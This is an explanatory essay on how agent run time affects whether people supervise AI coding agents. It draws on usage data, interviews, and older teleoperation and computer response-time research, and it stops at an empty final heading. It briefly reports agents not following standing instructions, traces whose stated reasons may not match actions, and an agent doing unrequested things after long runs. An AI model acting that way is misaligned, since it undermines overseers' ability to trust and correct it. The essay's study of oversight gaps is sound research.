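# How task latency changes whether humans actually supervise AI agents

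## Agent run time and the forms of human supervision

An AI agent plans and takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or running code, to reach a goal a person has set. A chatbot usually replies within seconds, but an agent may work for minutes or hours before it returns to the person who gave it the task. That person remains responsible for the result, and laws and company policies often assume that the same person supervises the work. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Whether people do supervise agents, and whether longer waits change how well they do it, are questions for research on human-computer interaction and for the much older study of how people monitor automatic machinery.

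### One task at three speeds

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers a small task to do with a coding agent. The agent had to write a function that adds up a member's charges and treats approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The researchers planted a flawed version that ignores refunds. If a member has a $40 charge and a $40 refund, it shows a balance of $40 instead of zero.

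Suppose first that someone asks a chatbot for this function. The code arrives in seconds, and the person reads it, pastes it into the program and runs it. They could notice the missing refunds at any of these steps. They may still overlook the error, but the program doesn't change without their involvement.

A coding agent does the same job in about five minutes. It opens the relevant files, edits them, writes and runs tests, and returns the finished change. The programmer Simon Willison timed a comparable job in June 2025. OpenAI's agent Codex took 4 minutes and 12 seconds to correct the text in his blog's link previews, and returned edits to two templates along with a passing test. With the billing function, the person could notice while writing the instruction that it never mentions refunds, or catch the problem when the change comes back. They could also catch it while the agent is working,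 but only if they are watching. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. A user who was reading email at the time would have found out only after the agent finished, if at all.

An overnight assignment is larger than a single function, such as rebuilding the entire billing system. The person writes a specification and goes to bed. If the agent mishandles refunds in the first hour, the mistake can spread into invoices, monthly reports and tests that the agent writes on the same wrong assumption. The person can catch it while writing the specification or the next morning. Ethan Mollick describes a real run of this length in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing. The model Claude Fable 5 worked for nine and a half hours from a 19-page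 design document and produced a piece of research software. Mollick, an expert in the subject, spent an hour with the result and spotted some errors and omissions. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a marketing customer story, Silas Alberti of Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says he told the agent to keep going until he woke up, and it worked for eight hours.

### Runs, turns and latency

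A run is everything an agent does on one assigned task, from the instruction to the delivered result. Each run has one or more turns, which are periods of work between points where the agent stops or the person steps in. Latency is the time from a person's instruction until the agent next comes back to them. If an agent works for an hour and asks permission for an action every six minutes, the run has ten turns, each with a latency of six minutes. If the user switches on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking about each action, the same hour becomes a single turn with a latency of one hour.

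Many agents display a trace, a record of their reasoning and actions, which the user can read during the run or afterwards. Work is synchronous if the user stays present while the agent acts, and asynchronous if the user leaves and comes back. Willison uses "asynchronous coding agents" for products that work in their own hosted environment and submit a proposed change at the end. However, the type of product doesn't determine whether the work is synchronous, since a user can watch a hosted agent closely or walk away from one running on a laptop.

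The length of a run is also easily confused with the difficulty of the task. Much public discussion of "long tasks" refers to the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The calculation does not use the agent's own running time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

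A model's time horizon can differ greatly from the length of its turns in practice. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares this with the company's records of Claude Code, its coding agent, where only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. We cannot predict from a rising time horizon whether waits will grow, because faster models shorten them while users who attempt more ambitious tasks lengthen them.

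The time horizon also does not show which tasks a person can safely hand over. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly when the results are hard to verify. METR adds that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human work.

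### Four forms of supervision

Watching an agent work is only one way to supervise it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) use interviews with software developers to distinguish four forms of supervision, which they call a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review.

A priori control means setting limits before handing over any task. A developer might list files that the agent must never delete, forbid certain code libraries, or keep a file of standing instructions about the project. In the billing example, the instructions could state that every balance calculation must subtract refunds. But people have to anticipate failures, often knowing little about how the agent works, and the agent may not follow the instructions anyway.

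In co-planning, the person and the agent plan a specific task together before the agent carries it out. They may draft a plan, break the job into pieces the person can test separately, or start from a fragment of code the person wrote. At this stage, someone might ask what happens to a cancelled charge. Developers find it hard to judge how much detail to give, because requirements that seem obvious to them may be missing from the agent's plan.

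In real-time monitoring, a person reads the agent's trace or action log during the run and pauses or stops the agent when something looks wrong. However, the reasons an agent gives in its trace may not match what it does, and correcting it halfway does not always work. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again.

In post hoc review, a person waits until the agent has finished, then reads the changed code, runs tests, or asks another AI model to assess the result. The reviewer then corrects the faults or sends the work back. Each new attempt may alter parts that were fine before, so the reviewer has to check everything again.

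The boundaries between these forms are not sharp. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked their interviewees what they did before, during and after a run, and they describe the resulting scheme as an organising device. A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single action, belongs to two of the forms, since the user decides in advance which actions require approval and then approves or rejects each one as it comes up. The scheme still shows how latency can affect supervision, because monitoring has to happen while the agent works. A person who leaves can't monitor at all and depends on the preparation and the final review.

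### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

A person can perform any of these activities without finding a fault. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is the observable actions they take to find evidence beyond the agent's initial output, such as inspecting the code, returning to the requirements or running additional tests. Effective oversight means they identified the fault and corrected it.

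The billing function shows how the three can diverge. A reviewer might rerun the example that came with the task, see the right answer and be satisfied. A more diligent reviewer might sensibly test a cancelled charge and still find nothing, because the function handles cancellations correctly. Only a test that includes a refund exposes the fault, and the reviewer then has to recognise what the wrong balance means. Someone who reads the code closely could find the fault without any test. It is a silent defect, one that passes the visible checks, and people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught one. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants failed to resolve 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

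For this reason, only effective oversight shows that supervision worked. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, because somebody has to know that a fault exists. Experimenters can plant a fault, but a company's usage records contain behavioural evidence, such as clicks, approvals and interruptions, and rarely show what the user missed. Anthropic uses "effective oversight" more loosely, to mean being in a position to intervene when it matters. Being in that position is necessary for correcting faults, but it does not establish that anyone corrects them.

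### Five routes from latency to supervision

Delay could affect supervision in at least five ways, and they call for different remedies.

The most direct effect of long run times is that users stop paying attention during the run. According to a long-standing interface design guideline cited by Pu and colleagues, a delay of about one second leaves a user's flow of thought intact, but after about ten seconds the user's attention goes elsewhere. Agents routinely take longer than that. Pu and colleagues are particularly concerned with the micro-wait, a pause of a few minutes that is too long to watch comfortably and too short for other serious work. A user who switches to something else during a micro-wait loses the chance to stop an error early and some of the context needed to judge the result.

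Staying to watch the agent does not solve the problem, because people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. When an agent works well for an hour and goes wrong once, the error is such a signal, and the user has to spot it in a long and often barely legible trace.

On long tasks, permission prompts can leave an agent idle until an absent user returns, which is a good reason to switch them off. Users who keep them on may begin to approve without reading. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. The company infers that many people approve by reflex. The inference is reasonable, but the figures don't prove it, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

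A longer run can also produce more work to review. Mollick had an hour to review the result of choices his agent had made over nine and a half hours. In another of his projects, a map of travel times, the model made hundreds of small decisions without his input. Even a fully attentive reviewer has to choose which parts to examine.

Finally, people use the time spent waiting to start more agents. Willison reported in 2025 that he had been hearing from engineers who ran several coding agents at once. The number of agents one person can direct, known as fan-out, has a limit. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* story about the Japanese company Rakuten, the constraint is human judgment, which does not increase with the number of agents. The story is promotional material about one customer's experience, but this claim does little to promote the product.

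### Confounders

Anthropic found less human involvement in more complex tasks in traffic through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Humans were involved in some form in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks, against 67% on highly complex ones. This gap doesn't show that people supervise less because a task takes longer, since it compares tasks by complexity rather than duration. Anthropic also offers two explanations that do not require the delay itself to matter. Approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and the complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

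Users' experience is therefore one confounder, because it influences both how long runs last and how much users check them. Claude Code initially asked new users to approve every action by default, so some of the change with experience may reflect people adjusting their settings.

Agent reliability is another confounder, because someone who has seen an agent succeed many times has reason both to assign it longer work and to check it less. Checking less may be sound judgement, or it may be automation complacency, which means checking an automated process less than its real failure rate warrants. Stakes have a similar effect. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they let agents run freely on prototypes and scrutinised changes to established software much more strictly. If prototypes also involve longer runs, the records will show long runs with little review even though waiting hasn't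 made anyone less attentive.

Output size complicates the analysis because it is both a confounder and one of the five routes. A longer run may produce more work and so weaken the review, in which case latency matters indirectly. But a fast model can produce an equally large change in two minutes, and it will be about as hard to review.

Some evidence also counts against a simple link between run time and supervision. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored their agents live, even though they mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly. The researchers suspect that tasks this small didn't need watching. People may therefore rarely monitor short runs for reasons other than fatigue or distraction.

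Causation may even run the other way, with a lack of checking producing longer turns. Every interruption ends a turn, so a user who never interrupts will record longer turns than one who does, even with the same agent and task. Auto-approve also lengthens turns where permission prompts would otherwise have stopped the work.

To isolate the effect of delay, an experimenter would have to give people the same finished work from the same agent, at the same stakes, and randomly vary only how long they wait for it. The experimenter would plant faults in the work and count those that people find and correct. This experiment would not measure any effect that latency has through larger outputs or additional agents, which would need separate tests.

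## How long agents run and how often people step in

Most of the evidence on how long agents work comes from the companies that sell them, because those companies hold the usage records. Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026. Its researchers sampled nearly a million tool calls from the public API but had no reliable way to link them into sessions. They did have complete sessions from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, and they timed every turn in them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the transcripts, so a Claude model sorted the sessions by complexity and by the reasons for stopping, which makes those categories less certain than the timings.

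### Most turns end within a minute

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work while the product improved. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. An extreme percentile like this one can move a good deal when the mix of users changes, even if no individual behaves differently.

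In two outside datasets, typical turns are similarly short, but the extremes are somewhat longer. One of them, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains almost 18,000 sessions up to September 2026 from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, 90% ended within 90 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The developers were early adopters who chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

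Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's analysis of Claude Code use at companies, reports a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its method counts in whole minutes starting at one, so the median is the lowest possible result. The longest turns include idle time, and one lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process. Jellyfish also found that the longest turns with Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes soon after the model's release and then settled near 90, which fits poorly with Anthropic's smooth trend.

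Most turns last under two minutes, so intervention rates averaged over all turns mainly describe waits in which the user has hardly had time to leave. Claude Code sessions typically have about four turns, so if the longest turns were spread evenly, roughly one session in 250 would include a turn longer than the 99.9th percentile. We can therefore learn very little from these averages about how people supervise an hour-long run.

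Jellyfish breaks human involvement down by turn length. It calls supervision low when the person is active for 30% of the turn or less. By this measure, 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length had low supervision, against 83% of turns beyond the 99.9th. But much of this gap would appear even if people did the same thing in every turn. Someone who types for one minute is active for half of a two-minute turn and about 1% of a 94-minute turn. The data also don't distinguish interruptions from messages that add context, and someone who only reads the trace isn't counted as active.

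### Approvals, interruptions and questions from the agent

In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic made automated checking of actions the default for new sessions on most plans.

More experienced users interrupt agents more often, even though they are also more likely to have stopped approving individual actions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic thinks the rate may be levelling off among the most experienced, but there are too few of them to be sure.

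The agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it asked for missing passwords or access, without which it may have been unable to continue. Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The stops matter most when nobody is watching, because a question can bring the user back.

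Baumann and colleagues found much less of this behaviour than Anthropic did, which surprised them. In their data, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. The two samples differ in their users and dates, and each team used its own classification, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Even with turns this short, users who object mostly wait until the agent finishes. In the same data, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure once the turn was over. That is about ten times the interruption rate.

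### Why interruptions rise with experience

Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the rise in interruptions is a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent and have a better sense of when to intervene.

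The same figures would appear if experienced users checked less. They might turn off approvals because the prompts are tedious, do other work, and interrupt only when a problem becomes obvious, such as when the agent seems stuck. They would interrupt more often than beginners because they could no longer reject actions beforehand, and they would miss any error that wasn't obvious.

The reasons for interrupting are compatible with both accounts. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Some were probably following the agent's work, but others may just have remembered something they had left out of the instruction. In a further 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and users can notice that an agent is taking too long without reading its trace.

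The change in settings could even account for the whole rise. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they use auto-approve. If auto-approve then grows from 20% to 40% of turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though users are as watchful as before under each setting. These rates are invented, but because such a shift is possible, the two published trends do not establish that people learn to monitor better.

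Selection may also skew the comparison. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

It is also unclear whether more intervention is a good sign. Anthropic's own employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this decline as progress, but presents the rise in interruptions among customers as evidence of oversight. Both may be correct, since interventions fall when agents improve and rise when users become more attentive, but the count alone cannot show which changed.

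*Wink* (2026) tested a system that helps coding agents recover from their own mistakes, and found that engineers who used it intervened 4.2% less per session. The paper describes interventions as a direct measure of the human oversight required. Failed tool calls also fell, which supports the interpretation that the agents needed less oversight, but engineers would also have intervened less if they had become less attentive.

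Several measurements would help show whether users are watching the agent. The simplest would be interruption rates for each approval setting, per minute of agent work as well as per turn, because longer turns give users more time to interrupt. Following the same people from their first session onwards would remove the selection problem. Researchers could also record whether the trace was on screen and how long an error had been visible in it before the user acted. Someone watching should stop the agent soon after it opens the wrong file, while others will react when the run drags on or the result looks broken.

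The best test would plant faults in the agent's work, some obvious and some that only a person following closely would notice. If experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work, they should catch the subtle faults at least as often as beginners do. If they have mostly stopped checking, they will catch only the obvious ones.

### Larger assignments and background work

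Anthropic's second study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It counts the agent's actions between instructions instead of measuring how long it works. Each prompt led to an average of about 10 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and occasionally to more than 100. Anthropic also used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and label who made them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

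The agent took about eight actions per turn when users kept control of how the work was done, and about 16 when they left the planning to it. Prompts from novices led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for prompts from experts. This gap shrank but remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of work and its estimated value. People who know a subject well therefore tend to have more to check after each instruction.

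There is only limited support for the idea that experts delegate more because they are better at checking. When a session ran into trouble, users rated expert reached a verified success 15% of the time, against 4% for novices. But the expertise rating is partly based on what users ask the agent to verify and whether they correct it, so a link between expertise and good supervision is built into the measure. "Verified" is also a modest standard, requiring evidence such as passing tests, saved changes or a satisfied remark from the user. A billing function that ignores refunds could meet it if nobody had tested a refund.

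The choice of product also affects how often people step in. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange in its chat and Cowork products, while the median Claude Code session producing one had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so harder or longer assignments don't explain the difference.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report OpenAI's figures for total agent work. They added up the running time of every Codex turn that a person started in a day, leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent work on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, and their total had grown by nearly 88% since early April. A daily total does not show how long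 each wait was, since 2.5 hours could be one long run or 200 turns of 45 seconds.

OpenAI is also an unusual workplace, because its staff know the agent well and can use it without limit. Only 10.7% of users there never ran more than one agent at a time during the week studied, compared with roughly two-thirds of users elsewhere. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model estimated those hours. Like METR's time horizon, they measure how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent ran.

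Data from other coding products point towards more work per instruction. According to *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, an analysis of GitHub Copilot records from June 2026, users gave instructions infrequently, and each instruction started a loop of autonomous work. The sample contained 761 million calls to AI models in 13 million sessions, or about 59 per session.

Cursor, a coding tool company, has published figures on agents that run in the cloud, which users can easily leave unattended. In June 2026, about a third of single-turn conversations led to a pull request (a proposed change to the software), compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. People who use background agents therefore often come back many times before the work is ready. Pull requests from the longer conversations were accepted slightly less often, at 59% against 67% for single-turn conversations.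 The longer conversations may have involved harder tasks, and acceptance doesn't prove that the code was correct.

Background agents account for more than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merges internally, according to Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), which summarizes a talk by Cursor's head of engineering for these agents.

*The Pulse*, a newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, reports a much faster change in Cursor's data. Within a month, the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40%. These developers have dropped one point at which they used to check the code. But a commit only saves a version of the work, and someone may still review it before it enters the main program. The newsletter therefore goes too far when it concludes that they no longer personally check the code.

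### What developers report doing

Interviews can fill some of the gaps in usage records. Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored a run live, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. The few who looked at a trace skimmed it. One developer said, "I don't care what it does in between." They discussed review after the run more than any other form of supervision.

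Small tasks seemed not to need watching, and a mistake that nobody noticed had little time to spread. In an overnight run, an unnoticed mistake can spread for hours unless the agent stops about as often as it did when the tasks were small.

When the developers did suspect trouble during a run, they often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time or conversation. This gives some support to the idea that people interrupt in response to obvious signs. One developer treated running time itself as a warning sign, having noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent began doing things nobody had asked for.

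Developers took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. Some checked its plan and assumed the agent had followed it, and others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries of the changes and tended to trust the agent when the material was unfamiliar. However, one developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked.

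The sample is small and narrow. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, who recruited through professional contacts and referrals. The researchers chose experienced developers who used agents at least weekly, and most worked at firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. The interviews are good evidence that some skilled users have these habits, but they don't show how common the habits are. They also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and they took place before the growth in long turns that Anthropic recorded that autumn.

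### What usage logs leave out

Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes without interruption. One user reads the trace throughout and finds nothing wrong, while another goes to lunch. The log of messages, approvals and interruptions will be identical for both. Software could also record whether the trace was open or how far the user scrolled, but a user can leave the trace open without reading it.

A reviewer's understanding is even harder to detect, because a log can show an unusually thorough review by someone who can't judge the code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. After admitting to being no judge of Go, the developer said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

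Classifications based on logs can also be wrong about whether a person was involved. When Anthropic checked its classifications of API traffic by hand, it found that the model had sometimes labeled traffic as having human involvement when there was none, for example because a transcript contained a message from a person who wasn't directing the agent. The classifications can miss human involvement too, because a customer's staff may later review the work in a system that Anthropic cannot observe.

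Most importantly, logs don't record errors that nobody caught. An interruption rate of 9% would reflect excellent supervision if users stopped exactly the 9% of turns that went wrong, but poor supervision if 30% went wrong. To judge the rate, we need an independent count of the turns that needed correction.

Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code before and after each saved change and counted the new vulnerabilities. The scanner found 0.47 per thousand lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the saved code, compared with 0.15 where people and the agent had both contributed. Users let through about three times as many of these vulnerabilities per line when the agent wrote nearly all the code, yet they pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner finds only certain kinds of fault.

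## How delayed feedback changes the way people direct a machine

Experiments on older machines can isolate the effect of waiting because the experimenters set the delay themselves. In usage records, that effect can't be separated from the effects of experience, approval settings and choice of task. The earliest experiments used remote-controlled arms, and a delay of a second or two was enough to change how people worked.

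### Move and wait

In the 1960s, engineers who wanted to operate machinery on the Moon from Earth knew they would see the effect of every command late. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) puts the round trip through a relay satellite at five to six seconds. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell at MIT studied how such delays affect operators. In one experiment, people grasped a small block with a gripper that moved in two directions, with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds.

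An operator can steer the gripper continuously and correct it as it moves, but a delay makes the effect of each correction appear too late, so the operator tends to overshoot. The operators instead made one movement, stopped until they could see where the gripper had ended up, and then made the next. Researchers call this strategy "move and wait".

Ferrell found that people followed it so consistently that he could predict how long a task would take. He needed only the time the task took without a delay, the number of separate moves it required, and the length of the delay. In simplified form:

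T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

The task takes T₀ + N(d + r) seconds, where T₀ is the time without a delay, N is the number of waits, d is the delay and r is the person's reaction time, about 0.2 seconds. A task that lasts 6 seconds without a delay and needs 14 waits takes 6 + 14 × 1.2 = 22.8 seconds with a one-second delay and 6 + 14 × 3.7 = 57.8 seconds with a 3.5-second delay. Halving the number of waits would cut the time with a 3.5-second delay to 31.9 seconds.

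Black, Sheridan's student, tested whether this held for a more capable arm that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. They watched on a television screen, and in half of the 360 trials Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. All three students moved and waited, though nobody had told them about this strategy. The delay made the tasks take roughly ten times as long, and the average time rose almost linearly with the number of waits. The delay added the most time to the final positioning, which required the most precision.

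Black stopped and repeated any trial that went badly wrong, so these times cover only successful attempts. In a study of remote surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, participants began alternating between moving and pausing once the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds, which kept them accurate but slowed them down. When the experimenters imposed a pace to prevent the pausing, accuracy fell substantially, and some participants could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

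### The origin of supervisory control

The distance to the Moon fixed the signal delay, but engineers could reduce the number of waits by letting the machine do more by itself. A person who guides every movement of a grasp has to wait after each correction, but only has to wait once if the arm can sense the block and close on it. Ferrell and Sheridan described this arrangement in 1967 as supervisory control. The person sets a goal and judges the result, while the machine runs the fast feedback loop on site, sensing and correcting its own movements.

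*Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter, describes a spectrum from supervisory control to direct control, in which the user controls the robot's motion without automated help. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes a system in which the person handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the computer carried out the well-defined ones. Supervisory control can help even when there is no delay, because a machine at the site can react to a slipping object faster than a distant operator can.

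A coding agent works similarly when it runs a test, reads the error, changes the code and tests again without consulting the user. But such a loop can correct only errors the machine can detect. A gripper with a touch sensor can detect that it is holding something, but not that it has picked up the wrong block. Likewise, a coding agent that relies on its tests can't detect errors in behavior they don't cover, such as the refund in the billing example.

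### Planning and checking on Mars

Long signal delays make careful supervision of planetary rovers slow. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. With a round trip of 20 minutes, the 14 waits in the earlier calculation would add four hours and 40 minutes to a six-second task. Rovers also have limited power and opportunities to communicate, so NASA's teams usually send one batch of commands for a whole Martian day (about 24 hours and 40 minutes). During a drive, the rover can use its cameras to measure wheel slip and steer around rocks, and it can stop if it exceeds a limit its drivers set.

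Preparing those commands takes a team of specialists most of a working day. Scientists choose what to examine, engineers check that the plan fits the rover's power and data limits, and drivers rehearse the movements in a simulation of the terrain. For about three months after the rover Curiosity landed in 2012, its team lived on Martian time and started work roughly 40 minutes later each day. When the team's working hours don't line up with the Martian day, the results of a drive can arrive too late for the next planning shift. The team then has to plan further ahead, and it generally avoids another drive until it has seen where the last one ended.

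Mars rover teams assign many people to one machine and give them hours to think, which makes sense because nobody can go to Mars to fix a mistake. In 2009 the rover Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand, and months of rehearsed manoeuvres failed to free it. Rover operations show that people can supervise a machine through long delays when they have that much staff and time, but a single person may direct several AI agents with a few sentences each.

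### Response-time limits for computers

Computer designers faced the same problem when people began using computers through terminals. Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, estimated how quickly a computer should give each of 17 kinds of response. A key press should have a visible effect within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, the next page of a text should begin to appear within one second, and most replies in a continuing exchange should take no more than two seconds.

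The argument for these limits is that someone in the middle of a problem has to keep the goal and the intermediate results in mind, and the longer they wait, the more likely they are to forget something. A delay does less harm after what Miller calls a closure, the sense of having completed a step. A designer may be content to wait a minute or two after working out an idea, but would find a pause of a few seconds intolerable halfway through.

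Miller predicted that efficiency would fall in sudden drops, rather than smoothly, as delays grew. He thought that for some tasks a ten-second wait might be no better than a five-minute one, because after ten seconds the person will already have turned their attention elsewhere. He thought real conversation with a computer was no longer possible when delays exceeded about 15 seconds. For longer delays, he advised designers to let users do other work and collect the answer when it suited them.

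In the same paper, Miller suspected that people who fill their waits with other activities will be satisfied with a result after less experimentation. If he was right, waiting for an agent takes up people's time and also makes them stop checking its work sooner.

Miller, a psychologist, called his figures "the best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to test them on skilled people doing real work. The familiar one-second and ten-second guidelines are plausible and have lasted well, but they go back to these estimates in Miller's paper. Jakob Nielsen repeated the guidelines in 1993 and added that during longer waits users need an estimate of when the computer will finish, especially if the delay varies.

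### How people adapt to a delay

Later experimenters studied how people change the way they work when a computer makes them wait. *Temporal Aspects of Usability* (O'Donnell and Draper, 1996) describes a 1992 study by Teal and Rudnicky in which people copied three-digit numbers into a computer. After each number, the computer paused before it could accept the next, and typing too early counted as an error.

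Teal and Rudnicky identified three strategies for handling delays. With delays of up to about 0.6 seconds, people typed continuously without looking at the screen. Between about 0.6 and 2.25 seconds, they estimated the length of the pause and typed when they expected the computer to be ready. With longer delays, they watched the screen until the prompt appeared. People therefore watched the computer most closely when it was slowest, though one might fear the opposite with agents. Even the long delays were only a few seconds, however, and the participants had nothing else to do.

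O'Donnell and Draper repeated the experiment with 12 people, who each typed 40 numbers at each of 12 delays. Only the last 25 numbers at each delay counted. The researchers saw people estimating the pause and found some evidence of screen-watching, but no clear evidence of continuous typing. They concluded that people switch strategies more often than the original study suggested, and not simply because of the delay.

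Participants in the repeat study generally waited longer and made fewer premature entries than those in the original, perhaps partly because they had to correct a wrong number before continuing, while the original study let them leave it. O'Donnell and Draper also expected people who had just made an error to keep looking at the screen for the next number or two.

### When a forced pause improves the work

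A delay can also make people think before they act. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, tested whether people plan more when each step takes more time or effort. In three problem-solving experiments, they varied this by changing the interface, including adding a lockout that stopped people from acting for a time after each move. With the lockout, people planned more and solved the problem in fewer moves.

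In other puzzle experiments, participants who had to move the mouse and wait 2.5 seconds to see the target arrangement relied more on memory and needed fewer moves. Their performance also held up after a ten-second interruption. Making people plan seems to work less well. When experimenters had people specify three moves in advance on a sliding-tile puzzle, the results did not improve and may have got worse.

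These pauses were much shorter than a typical agent run, but an experiment at the RAND Corporation used lockouts of several minutes. *Computer Systems Analysis Methodology* (Boehm, 1970) describes how 20 people, mainly graduate students, had two hours to choose sites for three emergency hospitals on a map and write rules for when ambulances should use the freeways. They tried to minimise the average response time, and a computer calculated the result of each attempt.

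The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One group could use the computer freely. After each result, the computer locked a second group out for five minutes, a third for eight minutes, and a fourth for varying periods that averaged five minutes. The researchers gave the fifth group free access but told them to limit their use as much as possible.

In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971), the group with five-minute lockouts found the best solutions on average and spent less of their own time. The group with varying lockouts did almost as well. People with free access used about twice as much computer time as those with restricted access, and the group that held back voluntarily nearly matched their results with half as many attempts. Eight-minute lockouts disrupted people's work, especially that of experienced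 users.

Participants generally disliked the lockouts, even in the groups that did well. Some of those working online felt pressure from the system to respond too soon. Seven and colleagues also found that people remembered their own problem solving inaccurately, which is a reason to be cautious about developers' interview accounts of how they supervise agents.

The experiment had only about four people in each group, too few to establish that five minutes is the best pause. Boehm also left some participants out of the analysis because their performance was so irregular, and he described the study as "hardly a predictor for any operational situation".

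The experiment is also hard to apply to agents because the lockout started after the computer had shown the result, so participants had something new to think about during the five minutes. Someone waiting for an agent has no result to study until it finishes, unless they read the trace. The experiment therefore supports giving people time to think after they receive feedback, but it does not show that late feedback helps them.

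### Planning more or following less

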